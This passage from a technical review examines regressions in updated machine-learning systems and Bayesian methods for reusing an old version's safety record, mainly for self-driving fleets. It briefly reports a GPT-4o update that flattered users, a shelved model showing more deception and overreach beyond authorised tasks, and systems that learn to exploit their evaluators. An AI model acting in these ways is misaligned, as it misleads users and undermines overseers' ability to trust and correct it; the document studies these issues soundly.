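where *D* measures how far apart the two outputs are, and *c* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 5, agreement counts six times as much where the old model was right. When they retrained a small classifier from a new seed, this cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the error rate only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Ordinary distillation, with *β* = 0, left 3.9%. Setting *β* to 20 brought the flips back up to 6.9% and raised the error rate to 33.6%.

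Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately whose outputs the system averages. One model's peculiar mistakes tend to cancel out, so two ensembles disagree less than two single models do. For the update from the small classifier to the larger one, the results were:

| Method | New error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips | Size of the new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 25.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 25 million weights |
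| Weighted distillation | 26.5% | 2.9% | 6.6% | 25 million weights |
| Ensembles of 16 models | 22.2% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 409 million weights |

The number of positive flips can be calculated from the other figures. Per 10,000 images, distillation prevented 197 negative flips but lost 265 positive flips, or corrections, so the new model made 68 more errors than it would have without distillation. The ensembles had a lower error rate and fewer negative flips, but both the old and new systems had to be ensembles, and each needed about 16 times as much computing. Yan and colleagues consider that impractical for large systems.

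Whether distillation is worth 68 extra errors depends on how the model is used. A crash is just as bad for a passenger whether or not the previous version would have avoided it. If all errors are equally harmful, the operator should choose the model with fewer of them. The argument for distillation is that people adapt to a system's known errors. Safety drivers learn where to pay attention, and engineers design backups around failures they have seen, so an unfamiliar error may do more damage than a familiar one.

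In the language tasks, the remedies didn't reduce accuracy on average. For a change of seed, Xie and colleagues cut negative flips from 4.3% to 3.0% with distillation and to 1.9% with an ensemble of five. For the larger BERT, distillation worked better, cutting the rate from 4.6% to 2.9%, while the ensemble cut it to 3.6%. They also tried training 20 models and keeping the one that disagreed least with the rest. This lowered the flip rate from 4.3% to 2.8% and, unlike an ensemble, needed no extra computing once the model was in use.

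But distillation made some skills worse. In the tests with 500 generated pairs, it removed all the synonym failures but raised the failure rate on one paraphrase test from 12.5% to 99.9%, and on one test of active and passive sentences from 9% to 65%. The average negative flip rate across the ten skills still fell, from 19.9% to 14.8%. These figures come from a single seed, and results varied greatly between seeds, but they show that a method for reducing regressions can cause new ones even when the average flip rate improves.

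*RAGFlip* (2026) mentions a method applied after training, weight interpolation, which mixes the old and new models' weights. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that keep the old model running beside the new one and either choose between their answers or combine them. This requires running two models and deciding when to trust the old one.

Sheng and Lu tested that decision by sending the 10% of questions with the highest apparent risk back to the old model. When they ranked risk by how far the two versions differed, those questions included 27% to 31% of the negative flips in three trials. Only one trial gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three programming problems. In the other two, the old model's mistakes cancelled or outweighed the benefit. Sheng and Lu chose this measure after seeing the results, so an operator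 choosing in advance should expect a smaller benefit.

### A growth model fitted to a retrained classifier

Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, applied reliability growth models directly to a learned component. Their data come from an image classifier that they attacked and retrained over and over. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe the steps:

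1. Train the classifier on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes until it reaches a set accuracy, such as 70%.
2. Alter another 10,000 photographs with two attack methods, which add noise designed to cause misclassification.
3. Test the classifier on a mixture of clean and altered photographs and count its mistakes.
4. Retrain it with the altered photographs included, then repeat the attack and the retraining, for example 30 times.

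Accuracy fell at first under attack, then recovered and improved as retraining continued. Faddi and colleagues fitted growth models to the first 90% of the record of cumulative misclassifications and checked the models' predictions against the rest. Models that included measured conditions, such as the strength of the noise and the mix of attacks, described the record more accurately than models based on the counts alone.

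The growth model assumes a fixed total of *ω* failures waiting to be found. In each round, the chance of finding any one of the remaining failures is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*g*

where *h* is a basic chance of discovery and *g* depends on the measured conditions. If *ω* is 1,000, *h* is 5% and *g* is 1, the model expects 50 failures in the first round and 47.5 in the second. If stronger attacks raise *g* to 2 in the second round, it expects about 93. The predicted failure rate can therefore rise, which makes the model more flexible than the classic ones.

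Even so, it represents the rise as faster discovery of a fixed number of failures, as the change-point models for ordinary software do. Retraining a classifier can create failures as well as remove them, and a model with a fixed total cannot represent the new ones. For example, a photograph that the classifier labels correctly after ten rounds of retraining may become a negative flip after the eleventh.

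A separate set of models used the measured conditions in each round to predict the change in accuracy. The best was a linear formula that included interactions between the conditions. These models can represent both decline and recovery, so they suit retraining better. But their predictions for the next round still depend on its conditions resembling earlier ones. The accuracy they track is also an average over clean and altered photographs, so it could rise even if the classifier got worse on clean ones.

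### Two updates at OpenAI

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

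The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update because of the favourable results.

By Sunday, two days after the release, user feedback and internal monitoring had revealed a problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The old version was still available, so OpenAI could undo the whole update without first working out which change had caused the problem.

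A larger A/B test would not have helped OpenAI detect the regression, because many people enjoy flattery and testing more users would only have made the company more confident in the update. Regressions are usually hard to detect because there are too few failures to count, but here the flattery improved the test results.

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

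"More deception" suggests that the model was worse than its predecessor in that respect, but a model could also fall short of a standard because the standard had risen. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release, and it has introduced safety cases.

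OpenAI caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in alignment tests before release, but found GPT-4o's sycophancy through users and monitoring afterwards. The clearest difference is that in 2026 OpenAI was testing for the behaviour that went wrong and let the result block the release. In 2025 the only warning before release was the testers' impression, and OpenAI gave more weight to favourable averages. One success doesn't show how many bad updates such tests would catch, since they can still miss a behaviour that nobody has thought to test for, as happened with sycophancy.

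GPT-6.1 Astra was blocked before it reached the public, so a growth trend fitted to failures in public use would include no data from it. The smoother such a trend looks, the more it may reflect the tests that stopped bad versions, and a developer that weakened those tests could not count on the trend continuing.

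## How much evidence carries over from the old version to the new

A new version has no record on release day, but the version it replaces may have a long one. Suppose a self-driving fleet has driven 275 million miles on one version without a fatal crash. That is enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the version's rate of fatal crashes is no higher than that of human drivers. If engineers then retrain one learned component, an assessor has to decide how many of those miles still count as evidence for the new version.

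### All of the old record, or none of it

One policy is to count every mile driven by the old version as evidence for the new one. The claim then applies to the new version at once, and the new version's own miles are added to the total. This is reasonable only if the update cannot have raised the rate of fatal crashes.

The opposite policy is to count none of the old version's miles. At 200,000 miles a day, the fleet would need almost four more years to make the same claim again, and any update during that time would restart the count. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, find this too strict. They argue that a small change can radically reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. It is hard to decide how much to discount it.

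### What a clean record is worth without an update

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that even if nobody changes a program, one that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. This applies when the assessor starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate.

The calculation is short. Suppose the assessor considers every probability of failure per mile, from 0 to 1, equally likely. Averaged over all of them, the chance of *n* miles without a failure is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of 2*n* miles is 1/(2*n* + 1). Given that the first *n* miles went well, the chance that the next *n* will too is therefore

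(*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1)

which is almost exactly 1/2 when *n* is large. For a further *m* miles the chance is about *n*/(*n* + *m*), so 95% confidence extends only to a further distance of *n*/19. After 69 million miles without a death, that is 3.6 million miles, or 18 days of driving for the fleet.

An assessor who wants to claim more than this needs evidence besides the mileage. For example, a car might have a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Deciding how much weight to give such evidence is difficult.

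### Conservative Bayesian inference for one version

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates, and revises it as the miles accumulate. Few assessors have grounds for a complete distribution, so many choose a convenient formula. When there have been no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on that choice.

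Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, asks for much less. Zhao and colleagues apply it to fatal crashes in these steps:

1. Choose the claim. Here it is that the rate is no higher than *R* = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate.
2. State only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports. The assessor is 90% confident that the engineers met their goal of *G* = 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor is also certain that the rate is no lower than *L* = 1 per million billion miles, because a tyre can always burst.
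3. Consider every prior distribution that fits these beliefs.
4. Revise each one in the light of the miles driven, and report the lowest confidence in the claim that any of them gives.

Nobody has to search through infinitely many distributions, because a theorem identifies the worst one. It puts the whole 90% exactly at *G*, since of all the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least likely. It puts the other 10% just above *R*. Any rate between *G* and *R* would satisfy the claim, and a rate far above *R* would soon reveal itself through a death. If *θ* is the prior confidence in the goal, the confidence after *n* miles without a death is

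*θe*^(−*Gn*) / [*θe*^(−*Gn*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*Rn*)]

With *θ* = 0.9, confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that an assessor needs without any prior belief. With *θ* = 0.1, it takes 476 million. Strong prior evidence therefore reduces the miles required, but weak evidence increases them. The method never supports a rate below *G*, however long the clean record, because the stated beliefs give no reason to expect one.

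By the same theorem, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst distribution now puts the 90% at *L*, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the engineers met their goal.

An assessment is conservative only for a specific claim and the assessor's initial beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that different claims have different worst-case distributions. An assessor who finds the worst-case distribution for the average failure rate and then uses it to calculate confidence in an upper limit will get an answer that is too optimistic.

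### Adding a no-worse belief

For an update, Zhao and colleagues keep the same beliefs about the old version and add the no-worse belief, which is that, with probability *φ*, the new version's rate is no higher than the old one's. The assessor has no separate belief that the new version meets the goal, and is certain only that its rate is also at least *L*.

The worst distribution now has three possibilities:

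| Possibility | Old rate | New rate | Probability | If *θ* = 0.9 and *φ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the goal | *G* | *G* | *θ* + *φ* − 1 | 0.7 |
| Both are slightly too dangerous | *R* | *R* | 1 − *θ* | 0.1 |
| The old one is nearly perfect and the new one slightly too dangerous | *L* | *R* | 1 − *φ* | 0.2 |

Suppose the old version drives *a* miles and the new one *b* miles, all without a death. Each possibility is then multiplied by the chance that it would have produced this record:

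- both meet the goal: *A* = (*θ* + *φ* − 1)*e*^(−*G*(*a* + *b*))
- both are too dangerous: *B* = (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*R*(*a* + *b*))
- only the new one is too dangerous: *C* = (1 − *φ*)*e*^(−*La* − *Rb*)

The confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers is *A*/(*A* + *B* + *C*) if *φ* is greater than 1 − *θ*. Otherwise, the guaranteed confidence is zero, regardless of the record.

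In the published example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim about it at 95% confidence. If *φ* is 1, there is no chance that only the new version is too dangerous, and the formula becomes the one for a single version with *a* + *b* miles. Every old mile then counts as evidence for the new version, which needs no additional miles to support the same claim.

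If *φ* is 0.99, confidence on release day is about 94%, and the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own to reach 95%. If *φ* is 0.8, confidence on release day is only 74%, and the new version needs 177 million miles according to the formula, or around 170 million according to Zhao and colleagues' reading of their graph. The fleet would take about three months to drive 19 million miles and almost two and a half years to drive 177 million.

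An assessor who believes only that the update is probably harmless needs more than twice as many miles for the new version as for the old one. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. The old version needed only 69 million miles because the assessor was 90% confident that it met the goal, but for the new version the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with good independent evidence that the new version meets the goal should state that belief as well.

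If a fleet gets a new version every two weeks, no single version drives 69 million miles, because the fleet takes almost a year, or about 25 versions, to cover that distance. If each of 25 updates has a 1% chance of being worse than the version before it, the assessor can guarantee only 75% confidence that the last version is no worse than the first. If the updates are independent, the figure is 78%, still far below the 99% for a single update.

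### Why more past success can raise the requirement

One would expect a longer clean record for the old version to reduce what the new one has to prove. It does so only up to a point. The table gives the further miles the new version needs, calculated from the formula:

| Old version's miles without a death | *φ* = 1 | *φ* = 0.99 | *φ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
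| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
| 360 million | 0 | 0 | 161 million |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 167 million |
| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 million |
| 20 billion | 0 | 59 million | 359 million |

At first, miles driven by the old version mainly reduce the weight of the possibility that both versions are too dangerous. After 69 million miles, that weight has fallen by more than half, while the weights of the other two possibilities have barely changed. By 360 million miles it is almost zero, and more miles with the old version can help little further.

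The old version's miles without a death can still weaken the case for the new one. A record of 10 billion such miles has a chance of about 34% if the old version's rate is *G*, but is practically certain if the rate is *L*. The longer the record grows, the more it favours the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect, and in the worst distribution that is the case in which the new version is too dangerous. From then on, every 99 extra old miles add about one mile to the new version's requirement.

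Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this distribution, because it implies that if the old version turns out to be superb, the new one must fall just short of the target. Experience would not normally support that belief, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out. They suggest that an absurd worst case may mean the assessor has overlooked some evidence or translated it badly into probabilities. It may also be the extreme of a set of individually plausible beliefs, in which case the assessor can't dismiss it just because it is unwelcome.

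The rise matters little in practice, because few versions will ever drive billions of miles. The lower limit on the requirement matters much more. With *φ* = 0.8, the new version still has to drive 161 million miles even with the most helpful old record. The old record is sufficient by itself at 95% confidence only if *φ* is at least about 0.96.

### How other assumptions change the answer

Salako and colleagues added the belief missing from the example, 90% confidence that the new version also meets the goal. They round the human rate to 1 death per 100 million miles, so a single version needs 75.5 million miles. With *φ* = 0.95 and an old record of that length, by their formulas the new version needs a further 79 million miles if the 90% confidence applies only to the old version, and 51 million if it applies to both. The second figure is about 25 million less than a single version needs,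 so roughly a third of the old record carries over. The best possible old record, about 460 million miles, would still leave 17 million to drive.

They also tried stronger forms of the no-worse belief. A single *φ* allows all the doubt to fall on the cases where the old version was very good, but some updates justify a stronger belief. For example, if engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the car, the new version should fail only in situations where the old version also failed, however good or bad the old version was. Stating the belief separately for different ranges of the old failure rate reduces the miles required when the old record is long, though the requirement still eventually rises.

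In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study systems that act on demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They calculate the highest average probability of failure that fits the assessor's beliefs. If the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and *φ* is 0.9, this worst-case average for an untested replacement is about one failure in ten demands, because the 10% doubt allows for a system that fails every time.

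Testing soon removes such extreme cases. If the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, 1,000 successful tests of the new one bring the worst-case average down to 0.00104. But it never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has expressed no confidence that either system is better than that. If the assessor is also 50% confident that the old system has no faults, 10,000 successful tests bring the average down to 0.000037.

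Littlewood and colleagues also found that a seemingly cautious shortcut can underestimate the new system's failure rate, even when assessors are certain that the update is an improvement. The shortcut is to take the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one, and then revise it with the new system's tests. In one of their examples, the old system's average failure rate is about 0.001. After 100,000 successful tests of the new system, the shortcut gives an average of about 0.000009, but the worst case is 0.000026, about three times as high.

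Even *φ* = 1, certainty that the new system is no worse than the old one, doesn't always justify treating the two as one system, because the new one could be better by any amount or not at all. If the old system was very bad, the new one might be only moderately bad, which is harder for tests to detect, and if the old one was excellent, the new one might be no better. Treating them as one is justified for the claim about human-level safety with the limited beliefs that Zhao and colleagues used, but not for an average calculated from a complete distribution.

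In 2022, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini extended the method in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change*. According to Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, the 2022 paper adds new results for using a car's safe operation before a change as evidence that the changed car is safe, assuming the change was an improvement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and Strigini published a version in 2024 that includes prior confidence that the software has no faults. They found that earlier operation can strengthen a claim when data from after the change are scarce.

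In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimated how much old evidence counts under new conditions. They were 80% confident that a car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90% confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter. For the claim that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, they found that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 summer ones, so the old winter evidence counted for about an eighth as much as the same amount of summer evidence.

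That figure is rough, because the paper reports a worst-case confidence of about 90% with 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, but a distribution that satisfies all its stated beliefs gives 85%. The paper also changes only the driving conditions and keeps the software fixed, leaving updates to future work. The same mathematics applies to an update, but *φ* needs different evidence. Weather records can show that summer has fewer difficult scenarios, but there is no similarly simple way to show that a retrained component is no worse.

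### Where the no-worse belief could come from

Littlewood and colleagues know of no assessor who has put a number on this belief, although people in several industries argue this way informally. They suggest several sources for the belief, as do Salako and colleagues.

The simplest reason to trust the update is that programmers mean to improve the software and succeed more often than not. *φ* should therefore be above 0.5, and Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value. With that value, the new version in the example with 69 million old miles would need about 303 million miles, more than the 275 million it would need if the assessor ignored both the old version and every prior belief.

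The history of similar updates could give a higher figure. Jones found that about 7% of repairs include new bugs. If an assessor treated every such repair as making the car more dangerous, *φ* for an update with one repair would be 0.93, and the new version would need 92 million miles. That is too harsh, since a repair can add a small bug and still do more good than harm. But an update often includes dozens of repairs, and Jones counted bugs of all kinds, not just those that kill people.

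An operator could use its own history instead. To support *φ* = 0.99 at 95% confidence, it would need about 300 comparable updates, none of them bad, which would take more than 11 years at 26 updates a year. It would also have to know that none of those updates had raised the rate of fatal crashes, and each version drove far too few miles to show that. This lack of evidence about rare failures is also why the assessor needs *φ*.

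For machine-learning models, the estimate of *φ* depends heavily on which history of updates the assessor uses. Sheng and Lu found that accuracy rose in 29 of 30 comparisons between language models, which might suggest a *φ* of 0.97. But when Li and colleagues tested for misconduct, only five of nine model families improved. The assessor needs a history of updates that were judged on the same kind of failure that the claim is about.

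The design of the update is a more promising source of evidence. If the update adds a monitor that can only stop the car, there is reason to expect no new dangerous failures, even without a count of past crashes. Some doubt remains, because a sudden stop can be dangerous. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a component can meet its own specification more reliably and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification doesn't match what the system needs. Waymo's school-bus recall had a similar cause, in that new predictions led older code to act wrongly.

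Engineers can also compare the two versions directly, in simulation or on recorded drives. Zhao and colleagues mention accelerated simulator tests before each release and libraries of regression tests. Such comparisons can raise *φ*, but only for the situations they include. A thousand recorded drives with no new error are weak evidence about an event that happens once in 100 million miles.

### Whether a growth model can supply the prior

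A growth model extrapolates from earlier versions to the next one, so it might seem a natural source for initial beliefs about the new version. Zhao and colleagues reject growth trends as direct evidence of safety but consider this use appropriate in principle. The forecast would only be a starting point, which data from the new version's own miles could correct.

The value of *φ*, however, depends mostly on which model the assessor picks. Jelinski-Moranda gives *φ* = 1 for any data, because it assumes that no fix does harm. In the earlier Littlewood-Verrall example, a fix had a 46% chance of raising the failure rate, so *φ* would be 0.54. Neither value is a measurement of how often updates do harm. With 69 million miles driven on the old version, the new version would need no miles of its own if *φ* = 1, but about 287 million if *φ* = 0.54.

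A growth model could instead supply *θ*, the confidence that the new version meets the goal. But according to Zhao and colleagues, the model needs a long series of hazardous events, and fatal crashes are too rare to provide one, while disengagements are an unreliable substitute. Better monitoring might solve that problem.

The other obstacle is that the method relies on strong beliefs about very low failure rates. An assessor who takes a "99% confident" statement from a growth model should first know that such statements have been right about 99% of the time. Analysts have rarely checked growth models at that level. Showing that the statements are wrong less than 1% of the time would take about 300 independent forecasts without a miss. Even then, the check would mostly cover ordinary updates, and the statements could be less reliable for an unusual one.

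### Failures that cluster or go unrecorded

All the mileage figures assume that each mile is independent of the others, but real failures often cluster, as Waymo's closed-lane entries did.

Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model an assessor who doubts that test results are independent, because one failure can make another more likely on the next test. In the extreme case, the software either fails every test in a series or passes every one. A program with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing them all would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however long the series. A program that fails independently once in 100,000 tests has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 in a row. A long clean record therefore eventually becomes evidence that the software is the less reliable program, and confidence in it falls as the successes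 accumulate.

Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. In one example, 100,000 successful tests give 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.000047 if the tests are independent. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. The effect is much smaller if the software might have no faults, but that is hard to believe of a self-driving car. A few isolated failures can also reduce the effect, because they show that the software does not simply pass every test or fail every test.

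Salako and Zhao studied a single version, so their results don't show how many miles an update would need. But doubts about independence apply to the old version's record as well as the new one's. A fleet that has driven 69 million miles mostly in mild weather may have a clean record because the driving was easy, and such a record would be weak evidence about either version.

Poor records can also change how much evidence an assessor needs after a failure. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving, and can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. If the monitor has never failed, it doesn't matter whether the log would have distinguished the two, but after one failure it can matter greatly. In one case, an assessor who knew which kind of failure had occurred needed about 10 trillion further correct decisions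 to regain the lost confidence, while one who knew only that the monitor had failed needed about a thousandth as many.

Knowing less should not make an assessor more confident. It can do so here because the detailed record leaves open the possibility that a good monitor would almost never make that particular mistake, which would make a single example strong evidence against the monitor. A log that combines both kinds of failure hides this possibility. Salako and Muhammad therefore advise an assessor with an incomplete log to calculate the result for every possible combination of failures and use the lowest.

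Their calculation doesn't cover failures that the log misses or mislabels, and they limit it to the periods between significant updates. In the fatal-crash example, if investigators blame another driver for a death that the old version caused, the assessor will accept that version after 69 million miles instead of the correct requirement of about 1.6 billion, and will then carry the mistaken conclusion over to the new version.

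## What safety cases for learning systems can take from a trend

An assessor who wants to reuse an old version's record needs a reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Many operators can point to a long decline in failures, but citing that decline in the safety case may not be enough.

### The trend argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The failure rate has fallen over the series of updates so far.
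2. The operator made the latest update in the same way as the earlier ones.
3. An update made in this way does not raise the rate of dangerous failures.
4. Therefore, the current version is at least as safe as the one before it.

Good logs can establish the first premise, and records of the engineers' tests and training methods can partly establish the second. Together, these two premises support only the belief that updates lower the failure rate on average. The third, the no-harm premise, needs separate support. With that support, the conclusion follows even if the failure rate has been flat for years, so the trend matters only as far as it makes the no-harm premise more believable.

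Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems with learned components. In their notation, a "side claim" states why a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. They note that outlines of safety cases often omit side claims for brevity, but that a real case must state and justify them. The no-harm premise is a side claim, which may be why people overlook it.

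Their templates also list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as 12 failures in the new version's first million miles after 3 in the old version's last million. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. For example, if the fleet moved to easier roads while its failure rate was falling, the trend is no longer a reason to think the new version is better, though it may be.

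### Tests before release

A regression library is a collection of recorded situations, often including past failures, that engineers test every new version on. If a version passes, those failures have probably not come back.

Suppose a test library holds 10,000 driving situations and the new version handles them all. If engineers drew the situations at random from the fleet's driving, they can be 95% confident that the version fails in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 situations. But if they chose situations in which earlier versions had failed, the result is weak evidence about situations that earlier versions handled well, where an update can cause new failures.

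A library also loses value with use, because engineers who retrain a component until it passes have in effect trained it on the test. Pan and colleagues warn that when a system improves itself, a higher score can mean that it has learned to exploit the evaluator. Keeping part of the library out of training and adding fresh random samples of ordinary driving would help with both problems.

Simulation can cover far more miles than road testing. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues. The simulated total is about 36 times the 275 million miles without a death that would support a claim of human-level safety. If a simulated mile were as good evidence as a real one, an operator could qualify every version from scratch before release.

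An update can make crashes more frequent in situations that the simulator can't reproduce. Suppose the simulator reproduces the situations behind 90% of fatal crashes, and an update halves the fatal crash rate in those situations but multiplies it by 20 in the others. The rate falls by 50% in the simulator, while the true rate rises to 0.45 + 2 = 2.45 times its old value.

Running both versions through the same simulated drives gives a better comparison than testing the new one alone, since some of the simulator's errors will affect both. Engineers can also concentrate on hard cases, as in the accelerated tests Pan and colleagues describe, which corrupt a system's inputs or impose bad weather and broken tools. Such tests are good at finding faults, but engineers can't turn the results into a failure rate without knowing how often the same conditions occur in use.

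### Staged release

An operator can also give the new version to a few cars first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence this practice justifies. They ask how probable it is that no mishap will occur over a limited period, such as the next year, instead of whether the accident rate is below some tiny number. A fleet's "confidence horizon" is the amount of driving it can do before the risk of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, and it grows as the fleet drives without a mishap.

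A simple case shows how the horizon behaves. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the cars are so safe that a mishap is practically impossible, and assumes nothing about the mishap rate *r* if that belief is wrong. After *n* miles without a mishap, the chance of one in the next *m* miles is at most the largest value, over all possible *r*, of

0.1*e*^(−*rn*)(1 − *e*^(−*rm*)) / (0.9 + 0.1*e*^(−*rn*))

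The numerator is the chance that the cars are unsafe, get through the first *n* miles by luck and then have a mishap in the next *m*. If *m* equals *n*, the risk of a mishap is at most about 2.6%. An assessor with no useful prior knowledge would put it at about 50%. To keep the risk below 1%, *m* can be no more than about 29% of *n*.

After 10 million miles without a mishap, the fleet may therefore drive another 2.9 million. At 200 miles a day per car, 1,000 cars would cover that distance in about 15 days, and 2,000 cars in about a week. Bishop and colleagues want operators to use such calculations to decide how fast a fleet may grow.

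The model assumes that the chance of a mishap is the same on every trip, but an update can change that chance. If the assessor treats the updated cars as a new system, *n* goes back to zero, and the worst-case risk is 10% however short the first drive is. An operator with a 1% risk limit would then need at least 99% confidence in the new version before releasing it.

Staged release limits the harm from a bad version, but it limits the evidence just as much. If ten of the 1,000 cars get the new version for two weeks, they drive 28,000 miles. A version that causes 12 serious failures per million miles would cause about 34 in the whole fleet over that time, but an average of 0.3 in the ten cars. There is a 71% chance that the ten cars have no serious failure, in which case the operator releases the version to everyone. A staged release would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file within minutes,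 but it would almost certainly miss a fault that kills someone every 100 million miles.

Some faults also depend on the date or the season. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. They point out that running a million copies for an hour each is a different experiment from running one copy for a million hours. A large fleet's first day with a new version resembles running many copies for a short time.

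The talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) objects more bluntly, listing phased deployment and "bootstrapping by miles" among schemes that won't work as people hope. It also describes safety testing without a driver on board as unsafe. The objection is strongest when prior confidence is weak. With 50% confidence instead of 90%, the worst-case risk is 50% at the start and 17% over a second stretch as long as the first. Bishop and colleagues assume reasonable confidence before the first car is deployed, so they need the no-harm premise, or something like it, before the miles can add to that confidence.

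Their method suits some vehicles better than others. They contrast cars sold to millions of people with machines that do a limited task in a protected place, such as a truck in an open-pit mine or a driverless metro train. The limited-task machines face less pressure to change quickly, so one version can stay in service long enough to build up a record.

### Undoing an update and limiting what it can change

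Rollback, which restores the previous version, lets a safety case rely on the claim that a worse version will do little damage before the operator removes it. This claim is weaker than the no-harm premise, and rollback provides no evidence about the new version's failure rate. The expected number of extra failures is the increase in the failure rate multiplied by the miles driven before removal. If an update raises needless emergency stops from 5 to 50 per million miles and the operator removes it after two days and 400,000 miles, it causes about 18 extra stops.

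Rollback works for failures that people notice quickly and can put right. It doesn't work for failures that cause rare deaths, and it is incomplete for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Pan and colleagues note that an agent's later behaviour can depend on stored task lists, permissions and credentials, and on effects it has already had on other systems. Restoring the old model leaves all of these in place unless the operator reverses them too. Rollback does help the assessor, because the old version's record becomes relevant again, provided the conditions of use haven't changed.

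Developers could instead limit what an update can alter. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suitable restrictions on the training process might make it possible to argue for the no-harm premise. If an update can affect the car's behaviour only in construction zones, which make up 1% of its miles, the old record still applies to the other 99%.

If that record shows that driving outside construction zones causes at most half as many deaths per fleet mile as human drivers do overall, driving in the zones can add up to the other half of the human rate. That allows about 55 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the zones. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars meet this limit takes about 5.5 million miles in construction zones without a death, compared with 275 million miles of driving everywhere. The test needs fewer miles because the cars are sent to construction zones. An ordinary fleet would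 have to drive 550 million miles to cover 5.5 million in the zones.

But the restriction has to hold in practice. A learned component may mistake an ordinary street for a construction zone and apply its new behaviour there. Retraining can also affect other behaviours that depend on the same weights, and even a well-contained change can cause older code to make errors, as Waymo's school-bus update did.

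### A monitor that stays the same

Engineers can retrain the rest of a car's software without changing the simple backup system that stops the car when it is in danger. If this backup system prevents nearly all accidents, the car's accident rate arguably stays roughly constant from version to version. Zhao and colleagues accept this as a first approximation.

But a changed learned component makes different errors, and the monitor may be worse at catching them. In this invented example, the monitor catches 99% of familiar errors, such as following too closely, and 50% of unfamiliar ones:

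| Per million miles | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors | 100 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar errors | 1 | 10 |
| All errors | 101 | 30 |
| Errors the monitor misses | 1.5 | 5.2 |

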